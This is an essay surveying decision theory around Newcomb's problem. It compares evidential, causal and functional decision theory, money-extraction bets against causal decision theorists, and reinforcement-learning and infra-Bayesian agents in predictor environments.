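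Neal thinks that in the lesion case an agent following EDT would pay for a test and then smoke whatever it showed, which he finds clearly irrational. But under EDT the agent should apparently avoid the test, at least if taking it is not itself evidence about the lesion. In Pollock's version, with equally common variants and an 80% accurate predictor, an untested agent expects $800,000 from taking one box, while a tested agent will take both and expects $501,000 on average. Under EDT, an untested agent should therefore refuse even a free test, and pay up to $299,000 to avoid one. This is almost as awkward for EDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares had already criticised the same aversion to information.

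A real statistical predictor wouldn't depend on one gene. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and the books they read. The predictor is right 80% of the time, but nobody knows whether it uses church lists, library records, restaurant bills or bowling scores. Neal argues that an agent who knew exactly how these things were connected with her choice and the forecast would plainly do best to take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible set of connections, she should also take both when she doesn't know which set is real.

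That last step is the dominance argument again, with causal stories in place of the two states of the box. A one-boxer will again object that her choice changes how probable each story is. Neal suspects that many one-boxers are doing what Shafir and Tversky called quasi-magical thinking. In Shafir and Tversky's experiments, some people cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they didn't know the other player's move, but would have defected if they had known it, whichever move it was. This may explain why some people intuitively prefer one box, but it is no argument against someone who has done EDT's calculation and accepts the result.

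### Beliefs, facts and whole populations

Sjölander's paper of June 2026 also calls for more explicit models, but he draws a more cautious conclusion. He writes each problem as a set of structural equations, which determine every variable from its causes and a random term that stands for everything else. An agent is one complete set of values for the random terms, and a population is a probability distribution over such sets. An intervention on her act replaces the equation for it with a fixed value. In Newcomb's problem, the equation for her payoff is

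U = x × A + z × (1 − Y),

where x is the small prize, z is the large one, A is 1 if she takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and Y is 1 if the forecast was "two" and 0 if it was "one".

He adds a variable M for the agent's own model of the world and a variable D for the decision theory she follows. EDT's expectation becomes E(U | A = a; M), and CDT's becomes E(U(a); M). Decision theorists often call such expectations subjective but rarely give the agent's beliefs and the facts separate symbols. Separating them makes it possible to distinguish a bad theory from a good theory applied to false beliefs. For example, a follower of EDT who wrongly thinks the predictor is guessing will take both boxes, and her mistake is in her model, M.

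On these definitions, EDT and CDT both use averages over a population. Sjölander proposes a third rule, *personal decision theory* (PDT), under which the agent maximises the utility she herself would get. Suppose smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for 40%. If everyone were well informed, followers of CDT would all smoke, making 40% of them worse off, while followers of PDT would smoke only if it was good for them. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understood CDT this way. Lewis's version fits, since its dependency hypotheses concern what the agent's own act would bring about.

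He proves that PDT does at least as well as any other theory on his policy-maker's measure, which is the average utility when everyone follows one theory. The proof assumes that agents' models are correct and that a theory affects their utility only through their acts. In Newcomb's problem, PDT recommends taking both boxes, because doing so gets each individual agent x more. But the second assumption may fail, since the agent's decision theory may also affect the forecast. The theorem then no longer applies, and PDT, like CDT, can do worse than EDT. The first assumption is also odd here, because an agent with a correct model of her own payoffs would know whether the opaque box was full, and Newcomb's agent doesn't know this.

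The mechanism determines Δ, the causal effect on the forecast of imposing CDT instead of EDT. If Neal's predictor relies on birthplace, height and an old survey, teaching everybody CDT won't change its forecasts, so Δ is zero and each person gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. If the predictor repeats its survey after the lessons, it will find that everyone takes both boxes and will leave all the opaque boxes empty. Δ could then be close to 1, if people following EDT would have kept taking one box. A policy-maker therefore needs to know when the survey takes place, but an agent in front of the boxes already knows that it is over, and EDT and CDT still recommend different choices to her.

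### Which node counts as the choice

The policy-maker intervenes on D and the agent on A, although both can use the same diagram. Anna Salamon had made the general point in a forum post of 2009, *Decision theory*. Judea Pearl's method for causal diagrams gives the consequences of setting any variable, but it doesn't tell an agent which variable to regard as her choice. Salamon describes three candidates:

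| What the agent treats as her choice | Newcomb's problem with a brain scanner | Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who can't scan her but runs the same algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Her action | Both boxes | Defect |
| The physical make-up of her brain | One box | Defect |
| The output of the algorithm she runs | One box | Cooperate |

If an agent sets only her action, the action no longer depends on its usual causes, so she must treat it as unconnected with the forecast and take both boxes, as CDT advises. If she sets the make-up of her brain, her choice affects what a brain scan finds, so she takes one box. The third option, on which she sets what her algorithm does, is close to FDT. It differs from the second when another system runs the same algorithm without examining her brain.

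A more detailed diagram can show an arrow from the algorithm to the brain and another from the brain to the action, but she must still decide which of the three to intervene on.

A reader's comment on the post proposes a predictor that looks only at a dot on the agent's forehead. A red dot goes with a mental defect that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot goes with a healthy brain. The reader thinks that all three kinds of agent would take both boxes, and would be right to do so. This is clear for the first kind. But if the defect *causes* the red dot, an agent who sets her brain's make-up should apparently choose the defect, because she would then get the million. The mechanism matters a great deal here, but only to an agent who already regards her whole brain as hers to set. A predictor that measures brain volume, as Neal's might, raises the same difficulty.

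### From nationality to simulation

Pragmatic FDT has an explicit condition for switching between verdicts. It recommends taking one box only where the agent finds a match she can exploit. Its defender applies it to a series of increasingly capable predictors, starting with MacAskill's, which predicts that Scots will take one box and the English will take both.

| Predictor | Advice | What she gets if all goes as expected |
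|---|---|---|
| Knows only her nationality | Both boxes | $1,001,000 if she is Scottish, $1,000 if she is English |
| Is a shrewd judge of character | Usually both boxes | $1,000 |
| Simulates her | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Simulates her, but she can tell when she is the simulation | One box if simulated, both if real | $1,001,000 |

The advice changes twice although the payoff table stays the same. Accuracy doesn't explain the changes, because a gene that matched people's choices 99.9% of the time would belong in the first row. An English agent might try to profit by faking a Scottish accent. If the fake accent changed the prediction, the predictor would be responding to accent rather than nationality.

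The second row is doubtful by pragmatic FDT's own rules. The theory weighs each match by the probability that it is real. With the usual prizes, it favours taking one box if the probability that the judge's forecast would change with her decision is above 0.001. The advice to take both boxes is right only if the judge is almost certainly responding to something else about her, such as her manner or education.

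Even in the first row, the answer depends on how the predictor learned about Scots. An agent can't change her nationality, but if the predictor surveyed Scots who decide by the same procedure as she does, FDT treats her choice and theirs as the same output of that procedure. It would then recommend one box if the procedure's choosing one box raised the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the Scots surveyed reason differently, FDT agrees with CDT, and only EDT can recommend one box.

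Learning more about this kind of predictor can lead a follower of EDT to two-box, but only if she learns something that makes her choice uninformative, such as her category and the forecast that goes with it. A full account of the mechanism need not include that. She might know how the survey worked, how large each category is and how its members choose, but not which category she is in. She can then agree with a follower of CDT about every arrow in the diagram and every probability, but they will still choose differently.

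## What bets and learning experiments show about causal decision theory

If two agents agree about every probability and still choose differently, learning more about the predictor won't settle their dispute. We can instead compare what happens to people who follow each theory. Newcomb's problem is a poor test because a follower of CDT doesn't lose anything in it. She expects the opaque box to be empty, so she wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet in which a follower of CDT hands over money she could have kept.

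### An offer that CDT accepts

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The table gives the buyer's profit.

| Seller's prediction | He buys box 1 | He buys box 2 | He declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $0 |
| Box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $0 |
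| Neither | $2 | $2 | $0 |

If he buys a box, it contains $3 only if the seller was wrong, so his expected profit is 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25. EDT therefore recommends declining.

CDT uses the buyer's probabilities for the contents before he takes his own choice into account. Suppose he gives probability p₁ to the prediction "box 1", p₂ to "box 2" and p₀ to "neither". Box 1 is then full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is full with probability one half or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least

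0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50,

so CDT recommends buying. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

This buyer believes the predictor is accurate. He can state the odds for any buyer, including himself, and he applies them as soon as he knows what he has chosen. He ignores them only while comparing his options, because CDT's formula doesn't condition on the act.

A defender of CDT could object that the "expected loss" is an evidential expectation, which is what is in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit to declining on Tuesday, and he knows he will buy a box. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other event he can forecast, so he expects it to cost $0.25 and pays the $0.20 to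 avoid it. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

A change of plan may not be a fault if something happened in between. For a follower of CDT, the predictor may have scanned him; a follower of EDT may have looked into transparent boxes. But the buyer learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday and loses no influence over the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this makes his inconsistency much harder to excuse.

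### Foresight, deliberation and chance

In the forum thread *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, a reader gives the simplest reply, that a sensible follower of CDT would foresee the loss and decline. The answer given there is that this forecast relies on a probability that CDT does not use. The buyer expects $0.75 in a box *given* that he buys it, but CDT uses his unconditional estimate, which is at least $1.50 for one of the boxes. He can use the forecast on Monday, when Tuesday's purchase is still something to predict, but it only leads him to pay the $0.20.

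Another reply is that he should revise his probabilities as he deliberates. Suppose he leans towards box 1. He then has reason to think the seller foresaw this and left box 1 empty, so box 2 looks better. As he shifts towards box 2, box 1 starts to look better again, and he settles only when he is equally inclined towards each. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't discuss this reply by name, but their bound of $0.50 holds for any probabilities he might reach, so revising them never makes declining look best. He still has to break the tie, and if the seller can foresee how he does so three times in four, he loses $0.25 on average. If she can do no better than chance, he gains $0.50 on average.

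The reply therefore depends on the buyer being unpredictable, a condition Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss. They allow him a coin whose result the seller can't foresee, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing it to choosing outright. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and the seller can exploit him. She can also watch whether he tosses the coin and empty both boxes if he does. Tossing then costs him about $1, so CDT advises against it and he faces the original problem again.

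The seller doesn't need much skill, either. If she is right 55% of the time about which box he will buy, she can put $2.10 in the other one. By CDT's calculation, the better box is still worth at least 5 cents more than its price, but buyers lose 5.5 cents on average. Most people are at least that predictable in similar games. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its code can predict it perfectly.

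### Repairs to CDT

Some defenders of CDT add a requirement of *ratifiability*, which means that a choice must still look best to the agent when she assumes she will make it. Two-boxing passes this test in Newcomb's problem. In the seller's game, none of the buyer's three options passes. If he expects to take box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If he expects to decline, both boxes are probably full and he should buy one. Choosing between the boxes by an unpredictable coin toss passes unless the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss.

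A different repair is to have the buyer follow on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. This saves the $0.20, but it doesn't help with the single offer, where there is no earlier choice. It also lets a trivial earlier choice change what an agent should do later. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. On one version of the repair, she should take one box because she would have committed to that on Thursday. If she hadn't had the peppermint decision to make, her first decision would have come after the scan, and she should take both boxes.

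Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about imprecise probabilities. The buyer might consider several probability distributions, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and another in which box 2 is, and judge each option by its worst case. If each box has, at worst, a 25% chance of being full, he should decline. He would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every distribution. This version of causal decision theory keeps the dominance principle and avoids the loss, but gives up ordinary expected utility.

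A defender of CDT can also point to the last row of the table. Three-quarters of the people who decline were predicted to decline, so both boxes were full and buying either one would have earned them a certain profit of $2. On this view, the buyers lost because they picked the wrong box. But this doesn't help a buyer find the right box, and a seller who could attract enough followers of CDT would still profit from them.

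### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The older argument from results concerns Newcomb's problem itself. In 1981 David Lewis reported that one-boxers taunted two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Yudkowsky and Soares likewise stress that agents who follow EDT reliably win the large prize in the standard problem. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that most people who take both boxes get $1,000 and most who take one get a million, but he still thinks taking both is rational.

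In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes two versions of the argument. The premises of the first are that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that rational agents maximise expected return. "Expected return" here means the evidential expectation, so this version assumes what a defender of CDT denies. The conclusion of the second is that one-boxers choose better, since this would best explain the observed difference in wealth.

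Wells answers the second version with a game in which the opaque box contains the million if an observer judged that the player has blue eyes. If blue-eyed players usually take one box and others usually take both, one-boxers end up richer, but only because they are offered full boxes more often. Each one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Similarly, if Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have, only people with that property get the chance to win a million. This reply goes back to Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis endorsed it.

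A player who knows her eye colour learns nothing about the box from her choice, so EDT also tells her to take both boxes, as Wells acknowledges, but someone facing the brain scanner may not know what it found. A one-boxer can add that the property the scanner detects is part of how the player decides, whereas her eye colour isn't. A two-boxer will answer that the player can't change either by the time the boxes arrive. The eye-colour game shows that wealth can be a bad guide to rationality, but whether it is a bad guide in Newcomb's problem depends on what one thinks an agent should hold fixed.

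### A fair coin and a light

Wells argues that comparisons of wealth are informative when everybody has the same opportunities, and he constructs a game of this kind in which EDT does worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A reliable predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and has set a light by the following rule:

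- If the box contains the cheque and the forecast is that she won't pay, the light is on.
- If the box contains the bill and the forecast is that she will pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

She may look at the light at no cost before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

The light makes paying for the box attractive to a follower of EDT. If the light is on and she pays, the predictor probably foresaw that she would, and when it has made that prediction, the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. If the light is off and she doesn't pay, the box probably holds the bill. With a perfect predictor, her conditional expectations are as follows.

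| Light | Paying $3,000 for the box | Taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

She will therefore pay $3,000 whatever she sees. She can work out beforehand that this would lose her $2,000 on average, while taking the box for free would gain her $1,000. So she prefers to pay the $2,000 fee to avoid the light and then take the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives both the same odds, so Wells concludes that the difference in wealth reflects a difference in rationality.

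A defender of EDT may say that her only problem is that she can't bind herself to ignore the light. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either, and they still do better. But critics of CDT can give the same answer about the Monday game, where followers of EDT keep their $0.20 without binding themselves. Each theory has a game in which its followers pay to avoid their own later choice. The light at least gives the follower of EDT new information, while nothing happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday. Still, whichever way the coin landed, the follower of EDT ends up $2,000 poorer than if she had looked and taken the box for free. An agent who chose her whole strategy in advance would avoid the fee in either game, but a follower of CDT who planned this way would still buy one of the seller's boxes and lose $0.25 on average.

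### Learners in environments that respond to their policy

These arguments start with an agent who already has a decision theory. Reinforcement learning instead lets a program learn from repeated play. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that have earned the highest rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learners in a Newcomb set-up came to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

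*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of learners whose rewards depend on both the action they take and their *policy*, the probabilities with which they choose each action. One example is a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others. If other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, careful driving may turn out better. But if such cars always drive carefully and other drivers know it, those drivers may cut in front of them, and the earlier results no longer apply.

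The learners in their main theorems estimate a value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. If the learner one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. The average rewards are then

one-boxing: 10p

two-boxing: 10p + 5

whole policy: 5 + 5p.

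The best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10. But at every value of p the learner finds that two-boxing pays 5 more, so it two-boxes more often. This lowers p and empties the opaque box. If the learner converges, it always two-boxes and earns 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one under which every action the learner takes is the best available given that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually stops choosing actions it considers inferior. A learner that stops exploring too soon may get stuck on one-boxing because it no longer tries two-boxing.

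Every environment in which rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy has a ratifiable policy, but learners don't always reach one. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts she will be. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner almost always takes the action it currently rates highest, so it can't settle on even odds. Another type, which varies its odds gradually with its estimates, was tested in a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad. It reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, provided it reduced its experimentation slowly enough.

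Bell and colleagues construct a game with three actions and prove that even a gradual learner almost surely never settles in it. They also tested learners in rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −10 for a loss, against an opponent that chooses each action with the same probability as the learner. The learners kept moving from one action to another, but Bell and colleagues could not prove that this goes on forever.

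By contrast, learners that assign values to whole policies converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider, as earlier work cited by Bell and colleagues shows. In Newcomb's problem, this means one-boxing. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues describe environments that simulate the learner and respond to what it would have done. They argue that doing well across many such environments requires self-reflection, and propose using the environments to measure it.

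### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is a theory of learning for agents who can't fully model their surroundings. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, a hypothesis about a string of digits might be the set of all distributions in which every second digit is zero, with no restriction on the others. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set.

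In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains how such an agent could deal with a perfect predictor in a repeated Newcomb problem. The agent can't calculate the forecast, so it allows for any forecast. It also assumes that a false forecast would be followed by infinite utility, so a false forecast is never the worst case. This assumption never conflicts with what the agent observes, because the predictor is never wrong. The worst case is therefore a correct forecast, which yields $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. Kosoy and Appel later found that they could replace infinite utility with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event.

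The method fails for transparent boxes if the predictor fills the large one according to what the agent would do on seeing it full. An agent that would take both boxes never sees the large one full, so it never tests the prediction that keeps that box empty. The method does work if the predictor responds to what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, report what they call the first implementation of a reinforcement learner of this kind. In their Newcomb test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and a predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability

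p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The average reward in dollars is 10 times the probability that the opaque box is full, plus 1 − p for the transparent box, where p is the probability that the agent one-boxes. This reward rises with p if 20α > 11, so if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns the same on average. At 0.9, one-boxing earns an average of $9 and two-boxing earns $2. Aryal and colleagues simulated a range of accuracies and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent always one-boxed above the threshold and always two-boxed below it.

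This result is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they write that "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting. The agent only had to compare policies using a known formula, and the threshold of 0.55 is the same as EDT's for these prizes. They say that EDT one-boxes for the wrong reason, but this test can't distinguish their agent from EDT. Planning for the worst case also seems to make no difference here, since the accuracy is known.

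It matters more in their other experiments, which have no predictor. In one of them, a program chooses repeatedly between two options, and in "risky" worlds the option that usually scores higher sometimes loses 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian learner that had assumed only 1% were suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian learner. A Bayesian learner with the correct figure did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian learner's caution lowered its score. It typically fell 39.6 points short of the best possible result, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian learner. The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems whose state doesn't change, so nobody has yet used it to test whether such an agent would discover an accurate predictor.

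### Reading a decision theory off a learner

Whether a learner takes one box can depend on whether the predictor forecasts its action or responds to its probability of choosing each action. Bell and colleagues mention that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomise unpredictably. The learner then records that one-boxing has paid better and keeps doing it, even though the same learner two-boxes when the predictor responds to its probabilities.

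If Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller predicts the learner's choice correctly 75% of the time, whatever it chooses, the learner will lose an average of $0.25 on each box it buys and learn to decline. If her prediction is instead drawn independently from the learner's own choice probabilities, the only ratifiable policy is to buy each box half the time, which earns $0.50 on average. The learner doesn't need a view about causation in either case.

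How the reward is calculated can also affect an agent's choices. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer. Such an agent's choices can reflect both the decision theory it uses to pursue the score and the one the overseer uses to calculate the expected utility of its action. Someone who saw only those choices might therefore attribute the overseer's theory to the agent.

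Experiments can show that a learning method never settles on a policy, fails to find the best one or takes disastrous risks, and engineers have good reason to avoid such a method. But average reward per policy, like Sjölander's average utility per decision theory, compares agents whose boxes the predictor filled differently. A defender of CDT can accept all the results and point out that in each round of Bell and colleagues' game, two-boxing earned a reward 5 higher than one-boxing would have.

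She could even recommend one-boxing to a learner that cared about later rounds, since one-boxing now may make it more likely to one-box later, which would cause the predictor to fill more boxes. Bell and colleagues normally exclude this motive in their one-state games by having the learner value only the immediate reward. Newcomb's agent lacks it because she plays only once.
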